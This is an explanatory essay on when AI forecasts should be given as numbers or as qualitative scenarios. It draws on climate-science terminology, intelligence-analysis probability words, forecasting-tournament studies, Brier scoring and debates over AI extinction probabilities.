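# When to report AI forecasts as numbers and when as qualitative scenarios

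## What separates a quantitative forecast from a qualitative one?

AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do and how they will change the economy and society. Governments use these forecasts to plan laws and budgets, and AI companies use them to decide what to build. Forecasters publish their predictions mainly as numbers, such as dates, percentages or curves on a chart, or as scenarios, which describe possible futures in words. Much of the dispute over AI forecasts is about which form the evidence can support. Climate scientists have argued about the same choice for more than twenty years, and their vocabulary makes the dispute easier to follow.

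### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, either with a probability ("there is a 60% chance of X by 2030") or without one ("X will happen by 2030"). A projection, such as "if the trend continues, X will happen by 2030", describes what follows from a model's assumptions, which the modeller need not expect to hold. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually published as part of a set and often without a probability.

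AI time horizons can illustrate the difference between a forecast and a projection. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon depends a good deal on the rate chosen. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a software engineering horizon of 217 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%.

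The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts the 50% figure for the best systems at about 12 hours in February 2026, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Hobbs and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the figure would double four times in the 28 months from February 2026 to June 2028, reaching 12 × 2⁴ = 192 hours, a little more than a working month.

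That is a projection. The arithmetic is correct whatever happens in 2028, and someone who thinks that progress will stop next year can accept it without contradiction. "There is a 60% chance that the time horizon will reach 192 hours by June 2028" is a forecast, and nobody can get it from the arithmetic alone. The forecaster also needs a view on whether the trend will hold:

P(X) = P(X if the trend holds) × P(the trend holds) + P(X if it breaks) × P(it breaks)

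Suppose she gives the trend a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, X is certain. If it breaks, she still gives X a 20% chance, because progress might break the trend by speeding up. Then P(X) = 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Only the 1 comes from the model, so she had to estimate the 50% and the 20% herself.

The two kinds of statement also go wrong in different ways. If progress stalls and the time horizon in June 2028 is 40 hours, the projection has not been proven wrong, because its condition was not met. The forecaster's record gets only slightly worse, because she had given that outcome a 40% chance. Many of her forecasts are needed to show whether the events she calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

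The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) draws the same line between forecast and projection. The IPCC is a United Nations assessment body, meaning an organisation or panel that weighs the evidence on a subject for decision-makers, as the International AI Safety Report does for AI. The IPCC's 2014 glossary, which the Swiss National Centre for Climate Services reprints on its page *Projection*, describes projections as conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". The IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* states that a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely".

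Even some specialists do not keep to the distinction. Bray (2013), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, reports two surveys of climate scientists. About 29% of respondents in 2008 and 28% in 2013 associated the word "projection" with probable developments, although the IPCC uses it for possible ones. Respondents who had worked with the IPCC were more likely to follow its usage. When asked what scientists make when they run a scenario through a climate model, 83% of them answered "a projection", compared with 69% of the rest.

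In the comments below Bray's post, the climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. argued that the distinction between projections and predictions is meaningless, because a projection is a "what if" prediction and most people who work on climate policy read it as a prediction anyway. Hans von Storch, who had written up the first survey with Bray, answered that possible and probable are different things and that the IPCC was right to name them differently. Von Storch has the better logical case, since a forecaster has to add something to a projection before it becomes a probability. But Bray's figures lend some support to Pielke's claim about how people read projections. If more than a quarter of climate scientists associate "projection" with "probable", newspaper readers will probably overlook the "what if" too. The surveys did not cover AI, so they are only indirect evidence about AI forecasts.

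### Steps of precision

How precise a statement is makes a second question, separate from whether it is a forecast, a projection or a scenario. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out a ladder for it. At the bottom are quantities that scientists understand too poorly to measure, and at the top are those for which they can give a whole probability distribution. The table applies a similar ladder to one AI claim, the length of software task that AI systems will complete half the time in June 2028. **The entries are illustrations. Their numbers are invented to show the form and are not estimates.**

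| Form | Illustration | What the author has to be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A team hands an AI system a large piece of software work and looks at the result some months later. | Which factors drive the outcome, and how they relate |
| Direction of change | The tasks will be longer than in February 2026. | Why the opposite change is not to be expected |
| Order of magnitude | Roughly 500 hours, give or take a factor of ten. | Why other reasonable assumptions would not move the answer to another order of magnitude |
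| Range | Between 100 and 5,000 hours. | What sets the outer bounds |
| Point estimate with an interval | 500 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 100 and 5,000. | Where the probability comes from, and why confidence in it is high |
| Full probability distribution | 10% chance of less than 100 hours, 25% of less than 200, 50% of less than 500, 75% of less than 1,500, 90% of less than 5,000. | The method behind the whole curve, including its tails |

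A range becomes an interval when the author gives it a probability, a step that is easy to overlook because the two numbers stay the same. "Between 100 and 5,000 hours" leaves open whether 6,000 is impossible or only unlikely. If the author calls it an 80% interval, the reader knows that the figure should fall outside it one time in five. The IPCC's guidance for its Fourth Assessment Report allowed a range to mean either upper and lower bounds or the 5th and 95th percentiles, so readers have to check which one an author means.

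A forecast expressed in words can also be quantitative. Mastrandrea and colleagues give a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, so an IPCC author who calls an outcome likely has made a quantitative statement without writing a figure. On the same scale, "about as likely as not" means a probability of 33% to 66%. IPCC authors may not use this phrase to express a lack of knowledge, because someone who has good grounds for 50% knows more than someone who has no idea, and the IPCC wants readers to be able to tell the two apart.

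### Where AI numbers come from

Most published numbers about future AI come from one of four sources. In trend extrapolation, an analyst fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. The 192-hour figure came from this method. A causal model represents the inputs to progress, such as computing power, data and better algorithms, and calculates what follows if they grow at given rates. The modeller can then test what would happen if an input, such as electricity for data centres, ran short. In an expert survey, researchers give their own dates or probabilities, and the organisers publish the median and the spread. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, many people enter probabilities on a precisely worded question. The platform combines the entries and scores them once the answer is known.

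Extrapolations and causal models give projections, which become forecasts only after someone judges the assumptions. Surveys and forecasting platforms give forecasts directly. These sources are not necessarily independent of each other, since a survey respondent may well have the METR trend line in mind when she gives a date.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

How quantitative a forecast can be depends on what its author does not know. Under parameter uncertainty, she takes the form of a model as given but does not know the right values to put into it. The doubling time is one such value. The long-run figure is seven months, but the Government Office for Science also reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or roughly one doubling every three months, though an estimate from two points is crude. If exponential growth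 continues from 12 hours, a three-month doubling time gives about 7,700 hours in June 2028, close to four years of a person's working time, while a seven-month doubling time gives 192 hours.

Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right form, for example the right curve or the right causes. In one of the curves that Hobbs and colleagues draw, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. Starting at 12 hours with a first doubling of seven months, the curve has time for only three doublings by June 2028 and reaches 96 hours. Measuring the present doubling time more exactly would not show whether it is about to lengthen. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty. This can happen because an interval that an analyst computes inside a single model covers only the values she varied, not the models she did not try.

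Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. For example, Hobbs and colleagues treat it as an open question how much the use of AI in AI development will speed up progress, "if at all". The effects of a large speed-up on employment, or on relations between the United States and China, would depend on responses that nobody has yet observed. The Government Office for Science holds that gathering more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this sort of uncertainty, and gives this as the reason for writing scenarios. Many forecasters would object, since they regularly put probabilities on such questions.

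### Scenarios with numbers in them

Forecasts and scenarios often mix numbers and words. Hobbs and colleagues describe four futures for 2030, from a stall to an acceleration, and include task lengths in them. In the one where present progress continues, AI systems do many professional jobs that might take a human a month. The researchers assign no probability to any of the four. The Government Office for Science scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on matters such as capability and adoption, but leaves their likelihood out of scope.

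A scenario report can also contain a forecast without numbers. One key finding in *AI Scenarios 2030* is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase." The Government Office for Science asks readers not to take its findings as predictions, but this one is stated without conditions or alternatives. By the definitions above, it is a qualitative forecast, on the second step of the ladder. The number in a "quantitative" statement about AI may measure the size of a change inside an imagined future or the chance that the future comes about, so it helps to check which.

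### The publisher's choice

Suppose an assessment body does not trust the 192-hour projection. If it publishes the number, readers may overlook that it is conditional and plan around a figure that would be forty times larger if the doubling time were three months instead of seven. Saying only that "AI systems will complete longer tasks" would be safe, but it would hide that even the curve with the lengthening doubling time implies an eightfold rise in 28 months, which an employer or a regulator would want to know.

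IPCC guidance for the Fourth Assessment Report required writers who could not be confident in a range to "use a less precise approach". But Mastrandrea and colleagues, writing for the Fifth, ask for the wording that "conveys the most information to the reader", and for findings "not so general that they lose substantive meaning". Publishing an unreliable number may mislead the people who act on it, but withholding it may hide what the evidence does show.

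## What does a number tell readers that words do not?

An assessment body that withholds a number it does not trust has to use words instead, and vague words can also mislead readers. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), the Joint Chiefs agreed that the exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government, but in their report to Kennedy they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable, and he authorised the invasion. The 30% figure might not have stopped him, but he would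 have known how likely his advisers thought the plan was to succeed.

### How readers interpret probability words

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent had met the same problem ten years earlier. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a March 1951 intelligence estimate in which he and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds the board meant. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant odds of 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest somewhere in between.

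The board's members had agreed on a sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the forecast. Any panel that writes by consensus runs this risk. A member who would say 20% and a member who would say 80% can both sign a vague phrase, and readers then cannot see that the two disagree.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give words for probability fixed meanings. They began with eleven phrases but settled on five because intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. They reserved "possible", without a modifier, for events to which an analyst could not assign odds.

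Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it. The ones he called "poets" objected that it gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent conceded the point about readers, adding "I deplore it". When the CIA later republished the essay, its editors noted that his efforts to quantify "did not prevail". American intelligence agencies eventually adopted official scales, but the meanings of the terms changed. Kent's "almost certain" ran from about 87% to 99%, while the 2015 guidelines start it at 95%.

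A published scale might still work if readers consult it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with the IPCC's scale. In the study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered, and said what probability they thought the IPCC's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others could also click a button at any time to see the scale, and the rest saw a numerical range next to the probability term in the sentence itself. The table gives the median answers.

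| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading without a range in the sentence | Median reading with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence gave no numerical range, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Individual answers also varied widely, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, which could have confused people. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

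Printing the range in the sentence helped somewhat, lowering the share of best guesses outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. But about two in five answers were still wrong by the IPCC's definition even when readers had the right range in front of them, which lends some support to Kent's poets.

These volunteers came from a single American university community. Budescu, Por and colleagues later ran a similar test with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Budescu (2016) puts the total at almost 11,000 valid responses (*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers who always saw the range beside the word came closer to the IPCC's meaning, and their answers differed less between languages.

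If readers treat AI reports the same way, then when an assessor calls a disaster "very unlikely", meaning less than 10%, they may think the chance is about one in three. When an assessor calls a new capability "very likely", they may underestimate the chance and prepare too little. Vague wording is therefore not cautious, because it pulls readers' estimates towards 50% in both cases.

Instead of printing numbers, a report can redefine its words to match how people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such scales from survey answers. According to Budescu, readers in Australia and the United Kingdom interpreted the terms as defined about 40% of the time under the new scale, compared with 26% under the IPCC's, so most readings still fell outside the definitions. Budescu recommends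 both redefining the words and printing numbers, and would let authors narrow the range when their evidence allows it, for example "likely (65%–75%)".

IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the international study. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, quoted Shreekant Gupta, an IPCC chapter author, who wanted the panel to consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change. He said representatives of 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the terms, because people who misread a word usually have no reason to complain about it. Kent's board members raised no objection either, since each assumed the others meant the same thing.

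### What rounding a forecast throws away

Even if every reader knew exactly what "likely" meant, the word would still cover a wide range of probabilities. That matters only if forecasters can tell a 70% event from a 90% event. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubted it. He asked what the difference was between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". Coarse words could plausibly even improve forecasts. People tend to be overconfident, so a vocabulary that keeps them from saying 99% might prevent their worst mistakes.

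Friedman and colleagues tested both ideas on 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The forecasters gave percentages in answer to yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

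The researchers first measured the error of the original forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better. They then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the range that a verbal term covers. If an analyst has only three levels of confidence, for example, the top level runs from 67% to 100%, so forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. Phrases such as "we believe" show only which side of 50% the analyst is on, so both forecasts become 75%. The researchers then measured the error again. The table shows the mean increase in error across questions, with the median in brackets.

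| Wording | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps ("we believe") | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven official terms (2015) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

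Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives 97% to an event that happens, her squared error is 0.03² = 0.0009. Rounding her forecast to 75% raises the error to 0.25² = 0.0625, almost seventy times as large. Even so, coarse language does the most damage to the best forecasts, which readers would most want to keep intact.

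The table supports replacing "we believe" with a number much more strongly than it supports replacing a well-made scale of verbal terms. For the whole pool of forecasters, the seven official terms added less than 1% to the error. But the calculation assumes that readers interpret each term correctly and settle on the middle of its range. Readers in Budescu's experiments did not do this, so the loss in practice is probably larger than the table suggests.

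The overconfidence argument was partly right. Across the whole pool, rounding the most extreme forecasts, those below about 14% or above about 86%, slightly reduced the median error. The benefit was greater with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Superforecasters lost accuracy from rounding even by that measure. Much of the argument about AI concerns events that most people consider improbable, such as a catastrophe within a few years, and an ordinary forecaster's exact percentage deserves the least trust for events like these.

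The answer to Lowenthal's question depends on who is forecasting. The researchers looked for the smallest number of steps to which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11 steps, each about nine percentage points wide, so a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance from her really are different. On the average question, the forecasters as a group needed only about six steps of roughly 16 points each, so the distinction would often be lost. The test was deliberately conservative and the true numbers of steps may be higher, but the results don't justify a forecast as precise as 62.3%.

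Friedman and colleagues found little sign that some people cannot think in odds, as Kent's division of his colleagues into poets and mathematicians seemed to imply. Once they had accounted for forecasters' overall accuracy, neither education nor numeracy predicted how finely a forecaster could divide the probability scale. Forecasters who had received an hour of training in probability did better, and so did those who worked in teams. The project assigned both at random, which makes it more plausible that they caused the improvement. An assessment body whose experts dislike percentages could probably teach them to use numbers.

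It is unclear how far these results apply beyond the tournament. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and none had a horizon of several years. A forecast made in February 2026 about AI time horizons in June 2028 looks about 28 months ahead, roughly eleven times as far as that average. Precision helped on both shorter and longer tournament questions, but even the longer ones looked only months ahead. IARPA also chose only questions that a referee could settle afterwards. Because every participant gave percentages, the study compares numbers with rounded numbers, not with forecasts originally written in words.

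The tournament closely matches questions such as "Will any AI system score above 60% on this test by the end of December?", but it offers much less guidance on what AI will do to inequality by 2045.

### What makes a forecast possible to score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then:

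Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty about the wrong outcome scores 1. Someone who gives 60% to an event scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Someone who gives 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81. The bolder forecaster does far better when she is right and far worse when she is wrong, so a single event cannot show which of them is the better forecaster. Over many events the averages can:

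| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average if 60% of such events happen | Average if 90% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

In both of the last two columns, the lowest average goes to the forecaster whose stated probability matches the actual frequency. This is no accident. If such events happen with frequency q, the average score for a forecast of p is:

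q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) depends only on how unpredictable the events are. The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. She therefore gets her best expected score by stating what she believes, and cannot improve it by exaggerating to attract attention or hedging to avoid blame.

Now suppose she had written "likely", which on the IPCC's scale could mean anything from 66% to 100%. Her score would be between 0 and 0.12 if the event happens, and between 0.44 and 1 if it does not. Without an agreed scale, we could not set even these limits. A referee could score the midpoint of 83%, but that would be the referee's forecast, not hers. Friedman and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their study, because they could not have scored a "high confidence" forecast without knowing whether its author meant 70% or 90%.

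Words tied to a fixed probability scale do allow one rough check. At least two-thirds of the events that IPCC authors call "likely" should happen, and someone could count how many do. But an author passes this check whether the events they call "likely" happen 70% or 95% of the time, so readers could not use it to find out which of two such authors gave them more useful information.

Scores also let readers compare very different kinds of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, maintains ForecastBench, a public test in which AI models and people forecast the same real-world events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 and the best in their sample. Superforecasters did better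 by a modest margin. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also puts superforecasters ahead in 2026, but Good Judgment sells their forecasts and so has an interest in the result.

A Brier score means little outside the set of questions it was computed on. Its expected value includes a q(1 − q) term, where q is the event's true probability, so even mediocre forecasters get low (good) scores on easy questions, where q is close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.1 might be excellent on questions about wars and poor on questions about whether the sun will rise.

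### How numerical forecasts about AI have fared

Most scored forecasts of AI progress concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), cites a September 2025 paper in which FRI compared earlier forecasts with results on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Both the subject experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on all three.

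Numbers can show readers how much forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its current panel of experts and superforecasters about AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. FRI describes the median forecasts on its AI research questions as low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best system to solve at least 60% of the hard problems by 2030. Reporting only the median would hide this group's forecasts, as would writing that "experts expect moderate progress".

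It is reasonable to doubt the value of numerical forecasts if experts keep getting them wrong. A reader who planned around their forecasts for MATH would have underestimated progress, and might have done better with a vague warning that it could be fast. A precise forecast that turns out far too low does more harm than an admission of ignorance, provided that the reader would have acted on the admission.

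However, FRI could detect the underestimate only because the forecasters had given numbers. A forecast that "AI systems will become considerably better at mathematics" would have come true whether progress was slow or astonishingly fast, so its author would have learned nothing from the outcome. Numbers let readers see whether the experts' forecasts were too high or too low, and let the experts adjust. FRI also plans to identify the forecasters who did best on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and look at what they believe about other matters. Scenarios that include dates and figures can be checked in the same way, which is why it was possible to grade *AI 2027*, a well-known story of rapid AI progress.

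The low forecasts on the three benchmarks are good evidence of one shared mistake rather than three separate failures. Someone who underestimates the general pace of AI progress will forecast too low on mathematics, academic questions and reading comprehension alike. The result does not show that the same people are poor forecasters in general or that they would also underestimate AI's effects on the economy.

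It is also unclear whether an assessment body would do better by choosing a different kind of forecaster. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with some near-term questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

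### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Given such a record, an honest AI forecast usually needs a wide range around it. Many experts worry that readers will see the range as a sign of incompetence, and some researchers argue that openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested the worry in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total.

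In the first experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text said that an official report had estimated the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. One group saw only that figure. Another also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

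Participants then rated their trust in the number on a seven-point scale. Across the three topics, the average was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty and 4.31 with the range, which was not a statistically significant difference. It fell to 3.51 with the verbal statement. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the verbal statement. When the researchers repeated the test with the unemployment figure, the verbal statement again reduced trust in the number but no longer had a significant effect on trust in its source.

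The likely explanation is that a range limits the doubt. A reader who knows that the true figure might be 5% higher or lower can still use the estimate, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves her to guess how wrong it might be. If so, adding a vague warning to a figure makes readers trust it less without telling them how far off it could be.

These findings may not apply to AI forecasts, because Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the present and the past, and people may judge uncertainty about the future differently. Their ranges were also much narrower. The unemployment range ran about 5% either side of the estimate, while the two doubling times worked through earlier gave a time horizon of 192 or 7,700 hours for June 2028. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not make readers consider the number significantly more uncertain. That is reassuring for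 forecasters who want to be open about uncertainty, but it also suggests that people may not read ranges carefully. These experiments don't show that a forty-fold range would leave trust intact.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

These advantages are easiest to demonstrate when the outcome is known soon. According to Good Judgment, only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench have resolved, and most of those had the shortest horizons. But many of the AI forecasts that matter most to governments are about the 2030s and 2040s.

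Scoring forecasts takes many questions as well as a long wait. Suppose a forecaster says 60% each time and the events happen 70% of the time. With 100 independent questions, chance alone would typically move the observed frequency by about five percentage points, so a ten-point error only just begins to stand out. There are not 100 independent questions about AI in 2045. Whether AI systems run companies, do most scientific research or have displaced most office workers by then depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. If progress stalls, forecasters who expected fast progress will be wrong on all these questions at once, and their average score will mostly reflect that one event.

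Forecasts of rare dangers are even harder to judge by their scores. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 and another gives 10%. A government might reasonably spend ten times as much on prevention if it believed the second expert. If a catastrophe happens, the experts' Brier scores will come too late to be useful. If none happens, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.01, both close to perfect, and the outcome will be only weak evidence that the lower forecast was better.

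A partial remedy is to ask the same question for several dates. FRI asked its panel what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have no more than one year of experience in 2026, 2030 and 2040. Once the 2026 figure is known, readers can give more weight to the 2040 forecasts of the people who were most accurate about 2026. This assumes that people who forecast well at short range also do so at long range, which is plausible, but nobody can check it for AI until the long-range questions resolve. The remedy also fails when forecasters do equally well in the short run. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by 2025, so readers can't use those scores to choose between the two groups where they disagree about the distant future.

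## Can a probability be defended when nothing like the event has happened before?

Forecasters can defend their numbers by explaining how they reached them, even when short-range scores cannot show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has managed this for forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

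They object to governments using these forecasts, but not to researchers or companies making them. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, since bettors are free to ignore them. But a government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, imposes a burden on people who may reject the forecast behind the policy. Its officials have to be able to explain the forecast to those people, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation. By this standard, even an honest best guess can be unfit for government use if the forecaster can't explain it.

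### Reference classes, theories and judgement

Most risk estimates rest on a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of a new one. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers. Using a different set of drivers might change its estimate by 20%, but the estimate would still be accurate enough for setting premiums. Philip Tetlock, who led much of the research on superforecasters, holds that even events that look unique have reference classes. For example, a forecaster in 2015 could have treated a Greek exit from the eurozone as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

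Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction by AI far more unusual than any event in Tetlock's work. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, and that most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

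A good theory can support a probability even when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the chance because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and no physical law connects these to a probability. Some researchers assume that a human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

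Forecasters with neither a reference class nor a theory can fall back on their own judgement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction through AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Opinions also varied within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons participants gave and found speculation and no quantitative models. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

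Even when experts disagree, one of them may well be about right, but a minister who has to choose between 12% and 0.25% cannot tell which one.

The minister might decide to trust whoever has forecast best in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecaster, because predicting elections has little to do with aliens. The tournament's short-range scores did not favour either group, and they don't help the minister choose between individuals either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

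Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate how many forecasts it would take to detect errors about rare dangers using scores. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take something like a trillion forecasts to tell from their Brier scores, with 95% confidence, which forecaster is better.

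That number depends heavily on the set-up, in which only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. A test of only rare events would be far quicker. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that is good evidence that her probabilities are too high, because correct forecasts would produce this result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With enough forecasts of rare events, we could therefore catch a forecaster who habitually says 1% when she should say one in a million. Someone could still object that none of those events resembled extinction by AI. The main problem here is the lack of a reference class, and the mathematics of scoring adds less difficulty than one would expect from the trillion figure.

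The essay also gives reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons to expect estimates that are too low because, they argue, advocates of restrictions rely on high numbers and should have to justify them. That is a view about who bears the burden of proof, and it does not show that the estimates are too high.

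### How much of this applies to capability forecasts?

Much of this criticism does not apply to forecasts of AI capabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Someone who forecasts next year's best score on a programming test can extrapolate from earlier scores on that test and similar ones, and she finds out within a year whether she was right. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a good record on such milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well on later ones.

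In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI and two partners checked the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems where a score of 1 matches human experts, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best system scored 1.13. On FrontierMath, which consists of difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the best score was only 2% when the survey opened. The forecasters did worse on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. In relative terms, that miss is still small compared with the gap between the extinction probabilities of 0.25% and 12%.

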